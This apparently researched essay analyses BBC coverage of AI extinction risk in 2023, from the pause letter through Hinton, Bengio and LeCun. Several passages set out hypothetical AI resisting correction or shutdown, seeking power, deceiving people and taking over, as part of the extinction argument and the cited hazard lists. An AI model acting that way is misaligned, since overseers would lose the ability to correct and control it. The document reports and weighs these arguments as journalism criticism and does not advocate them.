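# The BBC and AI extinction risk across 2023

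## The BBC and the AI debate before the spring of 2023

Between March and November 2023 the BBC published a series of news stories about the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans. Researchers call this extinction risk. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Philosophers and some computer scientists had argued about both for years, mostly among themselves. The stories began with an open letter that asked AI companies to pause part of their work, and continued up to an international summit that the UK government held at Bletchley Park. At each stage BBC journalists had to choose whose warnings to report, whom to ask for a reply and how much space to give each.

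### The broadcaster and its audience

The British Broadcasting Corporation is the UK's main public service broadcaster. It operates under a Royal Charter, which guarantees its independence. According to the National Audit Office's *Departmental Overview* (2022), its main source of funding is the television licence fee, an annual charge on households that watch television. The UK government had frozen the fee at £159 until April 2024. About 24.4 million licences were in force at the end of the 2022/23 financial year, according to the BBC's *Licence Fee Trust Statement*. Because the BBC takes money from so many households across the political spectrum, it has good reason to avoid appearing to take sides.

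The BBC also has a far larger news audience than any other provider in the country. Ofcom's *News consumption in the UK* (2023), a survey by the communications regulator, put the reach of BBC news across television, radio and the internet at 73% of UK adults. ITV, the next largest, reached 42%. Almost half of adults (49%) got news from the television channel BBC One, and 19% named it as their single most important source. The BBC's website and app reached 22% of all adults, and 58% of those who used websites or apps for news. Ofcom questioned 4,556 adults in two waves, the second ending on 3 April 2023, so the figures describe the audience at about the time the extinction story broke. Few of those people had ever met an AI researcher, and for many of them a BBC report would have been the first account of who the experts were and what they feared.

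The Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2023) found that broadcasters with strict impartiality duties, including the BBC, were the country's most trusted news brands, though only 33% of people trusted the news overall. That trust was under some strain. The BBC's chairman, Richard Sharp, resigned over his part in Boris Johnson's personal finances, and the BBC suspended and then reinstated the sports presenter Gary Lineker, who had criticised refugee policy on social media. Neither row concerned AI, but both suggest how closely people were watching the BBC for bias that spring.

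### Due weight and false balance

The BBC must treat controversial subjects with due impartiality. Its 2019 Editorial Guidelines, which applied throughout 2023, define "due" as adequate and appropriate to the output, taking account of the subject, the audience's likely expectations and anything the BBC has told the audience in advance. Its journalists must give due weight to the main strands of argument and question consensus. The BBC must also not endorse others' campaigns or let campaigners use it to change public policy, which is important here because the story began with open letters.

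Giving views due weight can mean giving them unequal time. If nine in ten specialists hold one view, a programme that gives each side five minutes misleads its audience about the state of the argument. *Impartiality*, a chapter in the 2010 edition of the BBC's guidelines, states that minority views need not get the same weight as the prevailing consensus, but that leaving out an important perspective can also damage impartiality. Ofcom's *Due Impartiality and Due Accuracy and Undue Prominence of Views and Opinions*, which covers broadcasters generally, also does not require an equal division of time between views.

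The rule was harder to enforce on the BBC's website than on air. Under Ofcom's *BBC Online Material* (2017), readers had to complain about an article to the BBC first and could then ask Ofcom for an opinion, which Ofcom could not enforce. Ofcom did not propose binding rules for what the BBC puts online until 2026, so in 2023 the balance of a web article was in practice up to the BBC's own editors.

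In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC on behalf of licence fee payers, published its *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science*, whose main author was the geneticist Steve Jones. Jones thought the coverage good on the whole, but found that journalists applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and so gave undue attention to marginal opinion on the MMR vaccine, genetically modified crops and, above all, climate change. He called this false balance, meaning that well-established fact was set against opinion as though the two were equal. One of his examples was an edition of *Newsnight*, the BBC's late-evening current affairs programme, in which a prominent climate change denier spoke first, last and longest about an inquiry that had dismissed the deniers' claims.

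The review also contained evidence of too little doubt in BBC science coverage, though people tend to remember it as a warning against too much. Researchers at Imperial College London analysed coverage from the summers of 2009 and 2010 for the Trust and found that contributors made cautionary comments about scientific claims in only a minority of cases. Three quarters of the broadcast news items about research concerned work that an institution had promoted with a press release. A BBC science story could therefore fail by inventing a dispute or by passing on an announcement without much questioning.

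BBC executives also disagreed among themselves about the remedy. Helen Boaden, then director of BBC News, told Jones that science should meet the same criteria as politics or sport. Jana Bennett, who had run the BBC's science department, thought science was different, and worried that audiences used to balance would assume every viewpoint deserved the same weight. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier report on impartiality for the BBC, said that one difficulty was knowing when a debate is over, and that dissenters should be heard even if they do not get equal time.

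Ponsford (2014), in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*, reported Jones's complaint that BBC News had failed to act on the review. Four years later the BBC sent its journalists a short internal guide to climate coverage, which Hickman (2018) published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. Under the guide, a report does not need a denier to dispute that humans have changed the climate, just as it would not need a guest to dispute last Saturday's football score. Sceptics may still have a place in reports on how fast the climate will change or what governments should do about it.

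### Why extinction by AI is a hard case

An editor covering climate change could find out where the weight of evidence and expert opinion lay. Jones could point to ice cores, temperature records and a survey in which 97% of specialists in atmospheric physics agreed that human activity had played a significant part. An editor in 2023 had nothing comparable for judging how seriously to take extinction by AI. The event had not happened, the machines that might cause it did not exist, and researchers of similar standing took opposite sides.

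It was therefore unclear who the minority was. Jones and Boaden had discussed the Australian scientists who thought that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. News organisations passed over the idea because it seemed eccentric, and the scientists later won a Nobel Prize. At the opposite extreme, they had discussed somebody who blames ulcers on demons. A reporter could not be sure which of the two a warning about AI resembled. By the standard of the climate guide, extinction risk is an open question, so sceptics should appear, but the guide has no advice on how much space to give them.

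The argument for extinction risk goes roughly like this. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all mental tasks, and there is no obvious reason why machines should stop at the human level. Engineers train such a system rather than writing out its goals line by line, and training may give it a goal they did not intend. Even without malice on anyone's part, a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or takes away its resources. If it could plan better than the people trying to stop it, they would lose control, and humanity would survive only if the system's goal happened to allow it.

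Doubters dispute several steps in that argument. In early 2023 they could point out that the available systems made elementary mistakes, and that nobody had shown how to get from software that predicts text to a machine that outwits its makers. Some think the urge to dominate evolved in animals and that a machine would lack it unless somebody built it in. Others expect progress to be gradual enough for engineers to find and fix faults, as they have with aircraft. The argument is also hard to test because it concerns machines that do not exist yet. A separate complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, could be right even if the argument is sound. Much of the disagreement is about whether greater capability itself brings dangerous tendencies, and how much warning people would get.

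The debate became news because of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It answers questions and writes essays or computer code on request, and anyone with a web browser could try it. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, which could take in images as well as text. Later that month, the pause letter called for a six-month halt to the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4.

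### Hawking in 2014 and Russell in 2021

The BBC was already reporting the warning in December 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking gave it an interview about the new software he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI. Asked about the software, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he reasoned that a machine able to match humans would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This is only part of the argument set out above, because in the quoted remarks Hawking explained why machines might outpace people but not why they would then harm them.

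Seven years later, the BBC covered the subject much more fully. It chose Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, to give the 2021 Reith Lectures, its flagship annual lecture series. He was the first computer scientist to give them. His four lectures dealt with jobs, war and human behaviour. According to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research centre Russell founded, their common theme was that the current approach to AI is wrong, and that if researchers keep to it, people will have less and less control over AI as its influence on their lives grows. BBC Radio 4's *AI* (2021) describes the last lecture as exploring what success in AI would mean for the future of the human species. Radio 4 broadcast it on 22 December 2021 and again the following March.

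The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, a digest of Russell's views for its website, includes his objection to treating AI as an arms race. He argued that fighting over control of general-purpose AI would be as futile as fighting over who has more digital copies of a newspaper.

A lecture series also differs from a news report. It presents one speaker's views, which the guidelines allow as long as the audience can tell that they are personal. Listeners in 2021 knew they were hearing Russell's case, and an audience asked him questions afterwards. Readers of a news story expect the reporter to have already weighed the claims to some extent.

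### How to read the articles of 2023

A few features of a news article show how its writer did that weighing: the headline, the opening claim, the people quoted for and against the warning, the point at which the first doubt appears, and the ending. These make up much of the article's framing, meaning what it presents as the problem, whom it treats as an authority and what remedy it implies. Order matters because many readers stop early. Jones was also looking at order when he noted who spoke first and last on *Newsnight*.

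The headline of the Hawking article attributes the warning to Hawking and keeps the word "could", and the opening sentence repeats the claim as his. Doubt appears as early as the fourth sentence, but only in a single line about unnamed others who are "less gloomy". The first named sceptic, Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, appears only after Hawking has given his reasons. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time" and was betting on a good outcome. Yet he allowed that a machine cleverer than people might conceivably destroy them, so he disputed the odds and the timing more than the possibility. The article then briefly mentions that the businessman Elon Musk was also alarmed. It ends on Hawking's fondness for his synthetic voice and doesn't suggest that anybody should do anything about AI. In this 2014 article, BBC News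 presented the risk of extinction as a great scientist's striking opinion and quoted no academic AI researcher on either side.

The evidence for 2023 is a selection of articles from the BBC's website, together with archived earlier versions of two of them. The earlier versions come from News Sniffer, a site that records how the text of a news article changes after publication, known as its version history. The selection covers only part of the BBC's output and leaves out radio and television, which made up most of what the BBC's audience saw and heard. All the articles deal with the extinction claim, so they can show how BBC journalists handled it when it came up, but not how much space it took up compared with stories about AI and jobs or AI and fraud.

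Any single article also needs to be judged with care because the BBC asks for a range of perspectives across its output as a whole and over an appropriate period. A web page that includes no doubter does not by itself breach due impartiality, since one may have appeared elsewhere, such as on the radio. But in the 2010 edition, at least, the BBC says that balance over time will not normally be enough on "major matters", which are usually questions of public policy of national or international importance.

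## The pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, March to May

### The report of 29 March

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI laboratories did not quickly agree to the six-month halt, and called for new regulators dedicated to AI. More than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

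The BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* appeared on 29 March, and a picture caption also named Musk. The headline counted him among the "experts", but he was an odd choice on expertise alone, because he had founded and funded AI companies rather than done research. He is third on the list of signatories in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, a reprint of the letter, after Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind ChatGPT, and Stuart Russell, the BBC's Reith lecturer of 2021. Almost every headline about the letter named Musk, according to AllSides' *Tech Experts, Including Elon Musk, Call for Pause on AI Development*, which compared coverage across the American political spectrum. Editors presumably wanted a name that readers would recognise.

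The BBC's reporter disclosed most of Musk's interests, telling readers that he was an external adviser to the institute, that he had co-founded OpenAI and later criticised it, and that his car company, Tesla, used AI. The reporter did not mention that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, which Reuters reported two days later. The omission was relevant because the BBC must not let campaigners use it, and readers could not see how closely the most famous signatory was tied to the campaign.

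The article opens by giving "fears of a threat to humanity" as the reason for the letter, but readers don't learn what the threat might be until about halfway down the page. The first specific dangers are misinformation and job losses. The reporter adds a forecast from the investment bank Goldman Sachs that automation could affect millions of jobs, and the view of unnamed experts that the effect is very hard to predict. The question of whether to develop non-human minds that might eventually replace people comes only after that, under the sub-heading "Outsmarted and obsolete", and the reporter introduces it with the words "More speculatively".

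The BBC followed the order of the letter, in which the signatories asked about propaganda first, then jobs, then non-human minds, and lastly about losing control of civilisation. But they asked all four questions in the same tone, so "More speculatively" was the reporter's own judgement. That judgement is defensible, since misinformation already existed in March 2023 and non-human minds able to replace humanity did not. The phrase is also vague, because a reader could take it to mean either that the danger was further off or that it was far-fetched.

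The reporter also never explained how such minds would come to replace anyone. The article came closest with a passage from an OpenAI blog post about the harm that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI" could do, but it did not explain that "misaligned" means pursuing goals its makers did not intend. It never used the word "extinction", and it told readers that some well-known people were frightened without explaining why.

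The 2014 Hawking article proposed no action, but the March article ends with the proposed moratorium and new regulators, followed by a reminder that the UK had ruled out a dedicated AI regulator. In March, the BBC framed AI development as a race between companies that governments might have to stop.

### What the version history adds

The final text of the BBC article has Russell speaking in favour of the letter and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, speaking against it, but many of the article's first readers would have seen neither. News Sniffer recorded five changes to the page. Two early versions, about two hours apart, mention neither man and differ only by an added link to another BBC item. The next version, about 20 hours later, adds both men and a sub-heading, "Slow down", with no other changes.

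Until the BBC added the four new paragraphs, the only outside doubt in the article was about the job forecasts, not the letter itself. The case for a pause came entirely from the letter and OpenAI's blog post, so for most of a day the BBC was close to relaying an announcement. Imperial College researchers had found a similar weakness in the BBC's science coverage more than a decade earlier.

Russell told the BBC that AI systems threatened democracy through disinformation, employment by displacing human skills, and education through plagiarism and demotivation. He then raised a "more general threat to human control over our civilization". He argued that reducing these risks justified the small burden of sensible precautions. Like the letter, he started with harms that people could already see, or nearly see, even though he had given the Reith Lectures on the loss of control.

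The article gave Russell three paragraphs and Narayanan one sentence, in which he accused the signatories of neglecting present harms for speculative ones. The imbalance is not obviously unfair, since the article was about a letter that Russell had signed and it quoted Narayanan after him. But Narayanan's complaint was about priorities, and even the final version quoted nobody who thought the replacement of humanity unlikely or who disputed the reasoning that leads to it.

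The version history is good evidence that the BBC published the article first and balanced it later, adding a supporter and a critic in the same edit. It does not show why. Russell may have been slow to return a call, an editor may have noticed the gap, or a reader may have complained. There are also no figures for how many people read each version. Interest in a news story usually falls quickly, so more people may well have read the article before the edit than after it, but this is a guess.

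Changing a story after publication is also ordinary practice. News Sniffer recorded two changes to The Guardian's *Elon Musk joins call for pause in creation of giant AI* (2023) and seven to The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I* (2023). The BBC's rules allow balance to be achieved over an appropriate period, and a day is a short period. But a radio listener who hears one side at eight o'clock may hear the other at nine, whereas someone who has read a web article has no particular reason to open it again the next day and seldom does.

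### Hinton's interview

Five weeks after the letter, the BBC interviewed a much better qualified source, the British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The interview took place on 1 May, the day he announced in The New York Times that he had left Google. Hinton had spent decades working on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. ChatGPT is built from neural networks.

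Geoffrey Hinton called some of the dangers of chatbots "quite scary" in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He thought that GPT-4 already knew far more than any person but reasoned less well, and that systems like it might soon be more intelligent than people.

His main reason was the way digital systems learn. A trained model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds. Engineers can run copies of the same list on many machines, give each copy different material, and then merge what they have learned so that every copy has it. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them has learnt it. Humans have to pass on knowledge by talking, writing or demonstrating, and most of it gets lost on the way. Readers were not told that in 2023 this pooling took place while a company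 was training a model, so a chatbot did not pick up a fact from one user and immediately pass it on to everyone else.

This argument was more specific than anything in the BBC's report on the letter, and a reader with no technical background could follow it. Like Hawking's argument about slow biological evolution, it covers only how machines could overtake people, not why they would then do harm. Hinton addressed that question when the BBC asked him about the "bad actors" he had mentioned to The New York Times. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which somebody like Vladimir Putin gave robots the ability to set their own sub-goals. A sub-goal is an intermediate step towards something else, as earning money is for a person who wants a house. Hinton feared that the robots might eventually decide they needed more power, which is useful for almost any purpose.

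Hinton's Putin example supplies the step Hawking left out, but ties it to a dictator. A reader could reasonably conclude that the danger would go away if no dictator got hold of the technology. Hinton's own worry was broader. He told Zhao (2025) that the risk he had wanted to explain in May 2023 was that an AI cleverer than people might not need them and might take over. By September 2026 he was making the point without mentioning Putin. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Hinton thinks an AI may derive sub-goals that make it want to get rid of people even if nobody means it to. The BBC's reporter isn't to blame for the Putin example, since Hinton chose it himself in reply to a question about bad actors. Still, nothing else in the written report explains how a system could become dangerous by accident. The closest it comes is his remark that governments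 must make sure AI is developed with thought about "how to stop it going rogue".

Other news organisations made the story starker when they repeated it. In Fortune, Taylor (2023) opened with a nightmare scenario in which chatbots like ChatGPT begin to seek power, but left out Putin and the robots. The Independent's *AI ‘godfather’ warns of ‘existential risk’ of robotic intelligence after quitting Google* reported what Hinton told the BBC, but its headline used a phrase that does not appear in the BBC's written report.

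### Who supplied the caution

Hinton did not want the work to stop. He told the BBC that in the shorter term he expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks, and that if everybody in the United States stopped developing it, "China would just get a big lead". This put him at odds with the pause letter, which the reporter had described a few lines earlier. He added that he was an expert on the science and not on policy. This part of the article gave a more moderate picture of him than the headline did.

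The reporter also included Hinton's age. He was 75 and said it was time to retire, which weakens the story that he gave up his job to raise the alarm. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) mentions a tweet in which he denied leaving so that he could criticise Google. He later told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 but had timed his exit so that he could speak freely. The BBC was less careful in reporting his regret. Hinton had told The New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, but the BBC wrote in its second sentence simply that he regretted it.

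Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that the company was committed to a responsible approach. His statement defended Google's conduct, which Hinton had praised, but did not address Hinton's argument about intelligence and power. The only other outside commentator was Matt Clifford, chairman of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who later helped organise the Bletchley Park summit. Speaking in a personal capacity, he agreed with Hinton that AI had an "enormous upside" but needed heavy and urgent investment to make it safe.

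The article includes no outside sceptic's view, although Yann LeCun was an obvious person to ask. It reports that Hinton was worried and that Bengio had signed the pause letter, but mentions LeCun only as their co-winner of a major prize. Readers were not told that he thought such fears greatly exaggerated, as he told the BBC in June, so the founders of the field appeared to agree.

The BBC may have added the more cautious passages late, as it did in March, though the evidence is weaker here. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, ran a shorter text credited to the BBC on the afternoon of 2 May local time, when it was still the early hours in Britain. RNZ's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* (2023) includes the nightmare scenario and the praise for Google, but not Clifford, the argument about digital copies or Hinton's view that development should go on.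 Some of the wording differs from the BBC's final text, which suggests that RNZ used an earlier draft, but its editors may also have cut the article to fit.

### The speeding train

The final paragraphs of the BBC article are in the reporter's own voice, apart from a paraphrase of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who had said that he did not fully understand everything his company's chatbot did. The reporter first gave useful background about the AI that recommends videos and filters job applications, but then mistakenly announced "the rise of AGI", explained this as AI that can learn to do a number of things within a remit, and gave ChatGPT as the example. ChatGPT in 2023 plainly fell short of AGI in the usual sense, which is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Whether anybody would build such a system, and how soon, was a large part of the dispute, but the article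 left readers with the impression that it was already arriving.

The reporter ended the article with "Make no mistake, we are on a speeding train right now" and the concern that the train might one day start building its own tracks. The second half restates Hinton's point about sub-goals as a metaphor, since a train that lays its own track chooses its own destination. The reporter hedged that half by calling it a concern, without saying whose, but did not hedge the first half. Progress in AI was certainly fast that spring, but passengers on a speeding train have no say in where it goes or when it stops, and Hinton had just said that governments were responsible for steering the technology.

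BBC journalists may offer professional judgements based on evidence, but not personal opinions on controversial subjects. The train image falls somewhere between the two. It would be unremarkable in a signed analysis, which readers know to be one correspondent's assessment. But this news report includes no sceptic, and it ends with an image that repeats the warning where a dissenting voice might have gone. In March a BBC reporter had used the words "More speculatively" to keep a distance from the idea of machines replacing people, but this May article kept no such distance. Two articles are too few to show a change in the BBC's general approach, and Hinton's standing may explain most of the difference.

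### The "godfather" label

That standing comes from work on deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for this work, and journalists often call them the godfathers of AI. Hinton explained the name in a 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said that for a long time most of the field tried to build intelligence out of logic, and he was one of the few people who believed, correctly, that artificial neural networks could work.

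Hinton's history in the field gives people a reason to listen to him about how these systems learn. It is a weaker reason to trust his forecasts of what they will do once they are cleverer than people, because nobody has experience of that. The label "godfather" blurs this difference. It also turns his resignation into the familiar story of a maker who fears what he has made, and a warning sounds more sincere when it is about the speaker's own life's work. The BBC's reporter used the word in the headline and the first sentence, before giving any of Hinton's reasoning. A few paragraphs later the reporter called Bengio "another so-called godfather", which is more sceptical and more accurate, because "the godfather" suggests a single authority and there were three men, who disagreed.

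Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and in an interview for Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* he said he hoped it would make people take his fears more seriously. British broadcasters, at least, still call him the "godfather" of AI. Kennedy (2026) used the nickname for Channel 4 News in November 2026, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

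### What Hinton has told the BBC since

The BBC's written report in May 2023 gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was. In December 2024 an interviewer on *Today*, Radio 4's morning news programme, asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about the odds of an AI apocalypse. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he answered, meaning the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 30 years. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, pointed out in its account of the programme that his earlier figure had been 10%. When the interviewer suggested that the odds had gone up, Hinton said "If anything", and added that people had never had to deal with anything more intelligent than themselves.

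Hinton's 10% figure is hard to interpret because he did not calculate it from data, and listeners cannot check whether it is nearer the truth than 1% or 50%. It does show that he thought survival was much more likely than extinction but the danger was far too large to ignore, and the May 2023 headline could not convey both.

In 2023 Hinton told the BBC that AI would do more good than harm in the shorter term. He was gloomier when Paddy O'Connell interviewed him for the BBC's *Newsnight*, on 20 January 2026 according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention* reports him saying that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something that was now "extremely dangerous", and that people were not taking the dangers seriously enough. By November 2026 he thought humans might turn out to have been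 better off never developing AI, Booth (2026) reported in The Guardian's *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*.

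## The extinction statement and the experts who disagreed, May to June

### A statement of 22 words

The pause letter carried few signatures from the leading AI companies, but the heads of three of them signed a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May. In one sentence of 22 words, the signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside such risks as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence gives no reasons and proposes no measures. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained to The New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies, and that a menu of 30 interventions would dilute the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also mentions the aim of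 showing how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

The statement was so short that journalists had to work out what the danger was. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* came out the same day. Its headline used the word "extinction", which does not appear in the BBC's report on the pause letter. The reporter kept the word "could" and attributed the claim to experts, much as in the Hawking article of 2014. The first signatories mentioned are the company leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio come further down, although neither was running a company that sold the technology.

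The reporter did not ask why executives would warn people about their own product. Roose at least called their position unusual, since many of them were racing to build the technology they feared. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) reported a common suspicion that industry leaders talk up the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. That suspicion may be unfair to some of the signatories, but the BBC had told readers about most of Musk's interests in March, and it should have done the same with Altman's.

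The BBC put the number of supporters at "dozens", while Roose wrote "more than 350". Both are literally true, but they give readers different impressions of whether the warning comes from the fringe. The BBC may have been working from an early list or counting only well-known names. Ireland's Business Post also wrote "dozens". Neither report says how many people had declined to sign, so neither number shows what share of the field agreed.

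### The scenarios the BBC chose

The reporter took four "disaster scenarios" from the centre's website. People could use AI to make weapons, such as chemical weapons developed with drug-discovery software. Misinformation could destabilise society. Power could become concentrated in fewer and fewer hands, which would help regimes enforce narrow values through surveillance and censorship. And people could come to depend on machines as completely as the humans do in the film *Wall-E*.

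Only the first of these has an obvious connection with killing everyone, and the article does not explain how chemical weapons would reach eight billion people. Misinformation, concentrated power and dependence could all be terrible, and might count as existential in the wider sense, but people would still be alive. The article does not explain this difference, even though its headline is about extinction and most of its list is not. Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, complained that week in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?* that he could not see how the dangers on the centre's site, apart from weaponisation, would lead to extinction. He wanted those who claimed they would to spell out how.

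The site listed eight categories of risk, however, and the BBC printed four of them. The other four can be identified from an earlier paper by the centre's director. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes eight hazards, and four of them match the BBC's list, down to the comparison with *Wall-E*. The rest concern what a system might do without any malicious owner. It might pursue a flawed measure of what people want to the point of creating a world they do not value. It might develop abilities or goals that nobody planned. It might deceive people, because deception often helps it reach its goals, or it might seek power.

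The four hazards the BBC left out are close to the argument that had alarmed Hinton. Cristianini's summary of the site names the same four dangers as the BBC's and ends with "and so on", so perhaps anyone looking for examples would have picked the ones easiest to picture. The omitted four don't fully explain how humanity would die either, but including them would at least have shown readers why the signatories were worried about AI itself and not only about the people using it.

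### Three critics and a reply

The fourth sentence of the BBC's report was "But others say the fears are overblown." The 2014 Hawking article introduced doubt just as early, but the only sceptic it named was the creator of a chatbot. This time the reporter quoted three critics by name: Yann LeCun, the third of the "godfathers"; Arvind Narayanan, who had also criticised the pause letter; and Elizabeth Renieris, a senior research associate at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Roose's report in The New York Times first mentioned sceptics just over halfway down, did not name them, and mentioned LeCun only as someone who had not signed. The BBC covered the sceptics better than The New York Times did, and better than it had in its own report on Hinton four weeks earlier.

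The critics' quoted remarks are less satisfying. LeCun tweeted that AI researchers most often react to prophecies of doom by "face palming". This describes his colleagues' reaction without giving a reason to reject the risk, and the description is itself doubtful. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Researchers who give that estimate do not expect such an outcome, but they are not dismissing it either.

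Narayanan had told the BBC earlier that current AI was "nowhere near capable enough" for such risks to materialise. That was a fair description of the chatbots of 2023, but the signatories were worried about later systems, which his remark does not address. Renieris told the BBC that she worried more about nearer risks, such as biased automated decisions that people cannot contest. She did not say that extinction was unlikely. A reader could therefore learn that respected people disagreed with the statement without learning why a machine more capable than its makers would be safe.

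Hendrycks replied in the article that present and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", because work on some of today's problems would help with later ones. The article supports him more than its layout suggests, because the two sides the reporter presented as opponents had some similar fears. Renieris feared a flood of misinformation and a transfer of wealth and power to a handful of companies, and the centre's list of scenarios includes both misinformation and concentrated power.

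The reporter's tone becomes cooler towards the end of the article. The reporter wrote that coverage of "the supposed 'existential' threat" had "snowballed" since March. The article then describes OpenAI's suggestion that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear energy, and quotes the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who said he wanted people "to be reassured" that the government was looking carefully at the risk. The remedy in March had been a halt, but by the end of May the BBC was describing a danger that companies and governments would manage together, and it quoted nobody on whether that was a good idea.

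### Bengio and the word "lost"

The next day, the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* reported an interview with Bengio, one of the signatories. Its second sentence repeats the headline's claim and attributes it to him. Further down, the article quotes him as saying that the situation is "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people inside the field, and that "You could say I feel lost." He adds that one has to keep going and encourage others to think.

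Bengio later wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on his own site, that the headline was "a statement I never made", to the BBC or to anyone else. By his account, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging, especially for someone who had built a career and an identity around bringing something good to society. The opening words of his version match the BBC's quotation almost exactly. His version does not include the sentence about feeling lost, and he does not mention that the BBC printed it.

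Bengio may be denying that he ever used the word "lost", in which case the BBC misquoted him. Or he may have said "You could say I feel lost", perhaps in reply to a suggestion from the interviewer, and be denying only that he said it about his life's work. The phrase "life's work" appears only in the reporter's paraphrase, not in the quotation. The BBC's page includes a video from the interview, with a title about Bengio comparing his emotions to those of the atom bomb's inventors. A full recording could settle the matter, but neither the article nor the essay includes a transcript.

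Even on the reading more favourable to the BBC, the headline is stronger than the quotation, which hedges with "You could say" and is followed by a sentence about carrying on. Other outlets then made the claim stronger still. Pringle's (2023) Fortune article, *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, kept the hedge but added regret to the headline, and Business Post's *‘I feel lost’* dropped the hedge. The BBC had already overstated Hinton's regret. Within a month, the coverage had portrayed two scientists who had changed their minds about a technical question as eminent figures in despair.

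Bengio's essay explains more fully why he changed his mind. He had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. After seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, he put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and after reading more about safety he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also described his distress and his fears for his 20-month-old grandchild, so the BBC was right that he was troubled. But the BBC article focuses mostly on his concern about "bad actors" such as terrorists, with one remark that systems smarter than people would be hard to stop. The reporter also mentioned "malicious AI" that might choose to do harm by itself, although the argument for extinction risk does not depend on malice.

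News Sniffer recorded nine changes to the page. In the first version, the BBC reported in the fifth paragraph that Bengio was the second of the three godfathers to voice concern. It grouped Hinton with those who were worried and left LeCun's view that such warnings were overblown for a passage on dissent in the eighteenth paragraph. Within 32 minutes it had moved LeCun up to the eleventh paragraph, directly after Hinton, so anyone who read that far saw that the three men disagreed. By the seventh version, the BBC had added background on AI and the passage about bad actors, and LeCun was back in the eighteenth paragraph, though still next to Hinton. The headline was the same in the first two versions, the seventh and the eighth. The eighth came two weeks after the seventh, and whether Bengio complained to the BBC in that time is unknown.

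The article also quotes Elon Musk among the worried, though his words don't fit its headline well. He put the likelihood of AI annihilating humanity at "close to zero but not impossible", well below the 5% median in the survey of researchers. Yet in March the BBC had named him in a headline as one of those raising the alarm.

### LeCun's case

LeCun's views got more coverage two weeks later, when he spoke to the BBC at a press event in Paris on 13 June held by Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* quotes him as calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Other outlets reported his reasons in more detail.

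According to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), he had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He rejected the step from intelligence to domination, which he called a projection of human nature on to machines. He argued that an AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that its makers would not build it if they realised it was unsafe. He compared the worriers to somebody in 1930 demanding to know how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet by then, and engineers later made it extremely reliable.

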